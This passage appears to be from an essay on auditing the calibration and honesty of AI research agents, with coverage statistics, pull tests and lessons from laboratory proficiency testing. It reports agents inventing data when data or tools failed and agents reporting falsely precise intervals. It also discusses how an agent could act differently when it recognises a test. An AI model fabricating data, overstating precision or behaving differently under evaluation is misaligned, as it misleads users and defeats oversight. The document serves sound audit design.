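Removing the pressure made the agents much more open about inventing data but barely changed how often they did it. According to the paper's text, every model invented data in every missing-data task, which doesn't match these counts. Disclosure is a large improvement, but an error bar calculated from invented data is still meaningless, and agents often left their main findings unchanged after admitting a problem.

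Three other tasks tested error bars more directly. They gave the agent too little evidence for a firm conclusion, and a run failed if the agent reported an implausibly narrow interval or a categorical conclusion. Four of 21 runs failed, two of them with Kimi. Three tasks run on models that are now old are weak evidence about current agents, but the design would be easy to reuse.

Audits should include incomplete or misleading data as well as missing data. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) tested agents whose tools sometimes malfunctioned. When a tool returned a partial or misleading result, most agents accepted it, and 27.8% of those runs ended in fabrication. The figure was 11–15% when a tool refused access, since a permission error is hard to mistake for data. A truncated file may therefore be a harder test of honesty than an empty one.

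### Tests with a known answer

Readers can't detect some failures from a single report. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 56 research tasks that 42 physicists had based on their own projects. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 46 of 168 attempts. One task was to measure the scale of baryon acoustic oscillations, a faint pattern in the distribution of galaxies left by sound waves in the early universe. In all three of its attempts, GPT-6 Astra built a pipeline that always returned a precise scale, even from spectra with no such pattern. Its intervals for weak signals were also uncalibrated. The later cosmological calculations were correct.

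A fitting program can report a small uncertainty even when the data contain only noise, because noise always resembles the pattern more closely at some scales than at others. The program picks the scale that matches best. The usual error bar then describes how sharply the fit worsens near that scale, assuming the pattern is real. Suppose a program searches between 0.8 and 1.2 times the expected scale. If there is no pattern, the best match could fall anywhere in that range, so its standard deviation is about 0.4/√12 = 0.115. An reported uncertainty of 0.02 would be nearly six times too small.

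A user whose data contain a clear pattern might never discover the problem, but running the same program on data without a pattern would reveal it immediately. One remedy is to compare fits with and without the pattern, and to report a measurement only if including the pattern makes the fit significantly better.

Agents test their own pipelines, but those tests can repeat the pipelines' mistakes. You et al. found a lack of rigorous thinking in 48% of the 143 GPT-6 Astra attempts that the grader marked as failed. A typical form was circular self-verification, in which the agent's check depends on the same wrong assumption as its analysis. Tests with known answers should therefore come from someone other than the agent, and any simulated data should come from a different model from the one the agent used.

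A good set of tests includes signals of several sizes, including zero. The auditor can add a signal of known size to real data, which preserves the real noise. The auditor can also measure how often the agent claims a false discovery by using data with no signal, which are easy to make by shuffling the columns of a dataset, as in the sanity checks described earlier. Weak signals deserve extra attention because intervals often fail near the detection limit.

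### How many tests are enough

For each test, the auditor records whether the interval contained the true value, then counts the misses. Suppose the auditor gives an agent 30 independent tests and flags it if five or more of its 95% intervals miss. An honest agent misses each time with probability 0.05, so the chance of a false alarm is

P(5 or more misses) = 1 − Σ C(30, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95³⁰⁻ᵏ = 1.6%

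where the sum runs from k = 0 to 4. If the intervals really cover the truth only 80% of the time, the same formula with 0.2 and 0.8 gives a 74% chance of catching the agent. The table adds two larger audits with similar false-alarm rates.

| Tests | Misses needed to flag the agent | False alarms | Caught if coverage is 90% | Caught if coverage is 80% | Caught if coverage is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
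| 30 | 5 | 1.6% | 18% | 74% | 97% |
| 100 | 11 | 1.1% | 42% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 24 | 1.7% | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Thirty tests are enough to catch severe overconfidence, such as the 46% coverage of GPT-6 Astra's intervals in *CausalDS*, but detecting a shortfall of five percentage points in coverage takes hundreds of tests.

Pulls provide more information from the same tests because they also show how large each miss was. If the reported uncertainty is honest, the pulls have a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are normal and "95%" intervals cover the truth only 80% of the time because they are too narrow, the pulls have a standard deviation of about 1.5. Checking the sum of the squared pulls from 30 tests, with the same false-alarm rate of 1.6%, would catch this agent 89% of the time.

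Pulls also show when an agent overstates its uncertainties, which counting misses can't do. An honest agent has a 21% chance of no misses in 30 tests, so a perfect record doesn't show that an agent's intervals are too wide. If an agent doubles its uncertainties, its pulls have a standard deviation of about 0.5 instead of 1, and 30 tests are almost always enough to detect the difference.

These calculations hold only if the tests are independent. Suppose 30 tests come from three datasets, and the ten intervals from each dataset either all contain the truth or all miss it. The false-alarm rate then rises to 14%, and the chance of catching 80% coverage falls to 49%. Adding more tests on the same three datasets wouldn't help.

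Mistakes in the answer key can also cause an audit to flag an honest agent. Experts who checked GPT-6 Astra's attempts in *FrontierPhysics* found that 9 of 168 had been wrongly marked as failures. If 5% of the "true" values in a coverage audit were wrong and always counted as misses, the chance of flagging an honest agent would rise from 1.6% to 16%. An auditor should therefore look into each miss before blaming the agent.

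An audit should separately report to users how often the agent declined, because an agent that answers only the easy tests may have excellent coverage.

### Lessons from laboratory proficiency tests

Calibration laboratories already face audits of this kind, called proficiency tests. An organiser sends the same object to several laboratories, each of which reports a value and an uncertainty, and compares the results with a reference value. The standard ISO/IEC 17043 sets requirements for the organisers, and ISO 13528 describes the statistics. A common measure is the En score:

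En = (x − X) / √(U² + U_ref²)

Here x is the laboratory's result, X is the reference value, and U and U_ref are their expanded uncertainties, normally twice the standard uncertainties (k = 2). A score between −1 and 1 is satisfactory. En is then half the pull, and a laboratory that reports its uncertainty honestly scores outside this range about 5% of the time.

Suppose the reference value for the running example is 8.8, with an expanded uncertainty of 0.2. With the full error budget, the agent reports 10.0 ± 1.4, so En is 1.2/√(1.4² + 0.2²) = 0.85, which is satisfactory. The table shows the results for other reports.

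| Reported result (k = 2) | En | z | Uncertainty no more than 2.0? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0 ± 1.4, full budget | 0.85 | 1.7 | Yes |
| 10.0 ± 0.72, model term missing | 1.61 | 1.7 | Yes |
| 10.0 ± 0.4, statistical error only | 2.68 | 1.7 | Yes |
| 10.0 ± 5.0, padded | 0.24 | 1.7 | No |
| 14.0 ± 6.0, poor and padded | 0.87 | 7.4 | No |

The En score flags both reports with missing terms. But it rates the padded report best and passes an estimate of 14.0, which is far from the reference value. As with pulls, any error can pass if the reported uncertainty is large enough.

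The z score in the third column divides the error by a standard deviation that the organiser chooses, here 0.7, and scores between −2 and 2 are satisfactory. Padding the stated uncertainty doesn't change this score, so the 14.0 fails. The padded 10.0 still passes because its estimate is close enough, even though its interval is too wide to be useful. The last column therefore sets a limit on the uncertainty. ISO 13528 also suggests checking whether a stated uncertainty is implausibly small or large, given the uncertainty of the reference value and the spread of the participants' results. Only the report with the full budget passes every check in the table.

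The auditor has to consider the available data when choosing the limit. The particle physics agents lacked some of the original calibrations, so a fair limit for them would be based on what an expert could achieve with the same files.

### Whether an agent behaves the same in a test

An audit is informative only if the agent works the same way when nobody is testing it. Under ISO/IEC 17043, organisers tell laboratories to treat test objects like routine samples, because results obtained with extra care would not represent their usual work. An agent could also treat tests differently, by including a generous allowance for model uncertainty when a task looks like a benchmark and leaving it out when a client seems to want a precise answer.

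Agents can often tell when data are artificial. The agents that Gunsilius and colleagues tested noticed when a sample size didn't match its description. Sometimes the set-up reveals the test, as in Zhou's pipeline, which labels simulated observations as synthetic. The labels keep invented values out of reports but also show the agents which data are a test.

Telling agents the rules doesn't guarantee that they'll follow them either. Lee and colleagues told agents in advance that the numbers in their papers had to match the logs, and most of the papers still failed the integrity check. Many failures in these audits are therefore probably carelessness that an agent would also show in real work.

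None of these audits compared an agent's error bars in recognisable tests with those in routine work. An auditor could easily do this by giving an agent the same data in two separate sessions, once as a benchmark and once as a client request, and comparing the widths of the intervals. If the framing made no difference and the auditor ran 20 such pairs, the client's interval would be narrower in 15 or more of them only about 2% of the time.

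Hiding tests among real tasks is a stronger method. In September 2010, a small group secretly added a fake signal to the data from the LIGO and Virgo gravitational-wave detectors. The other scientists knew this could happen, but not when. They analysed the signal as a possible discovery for about six months and prepared a paper before learning that it was fake. An organisation that uses agents for many similar analyses could do the same by occasionally adding a known effect to a dataset, provided someone intercepts the report before anyone acts on it.
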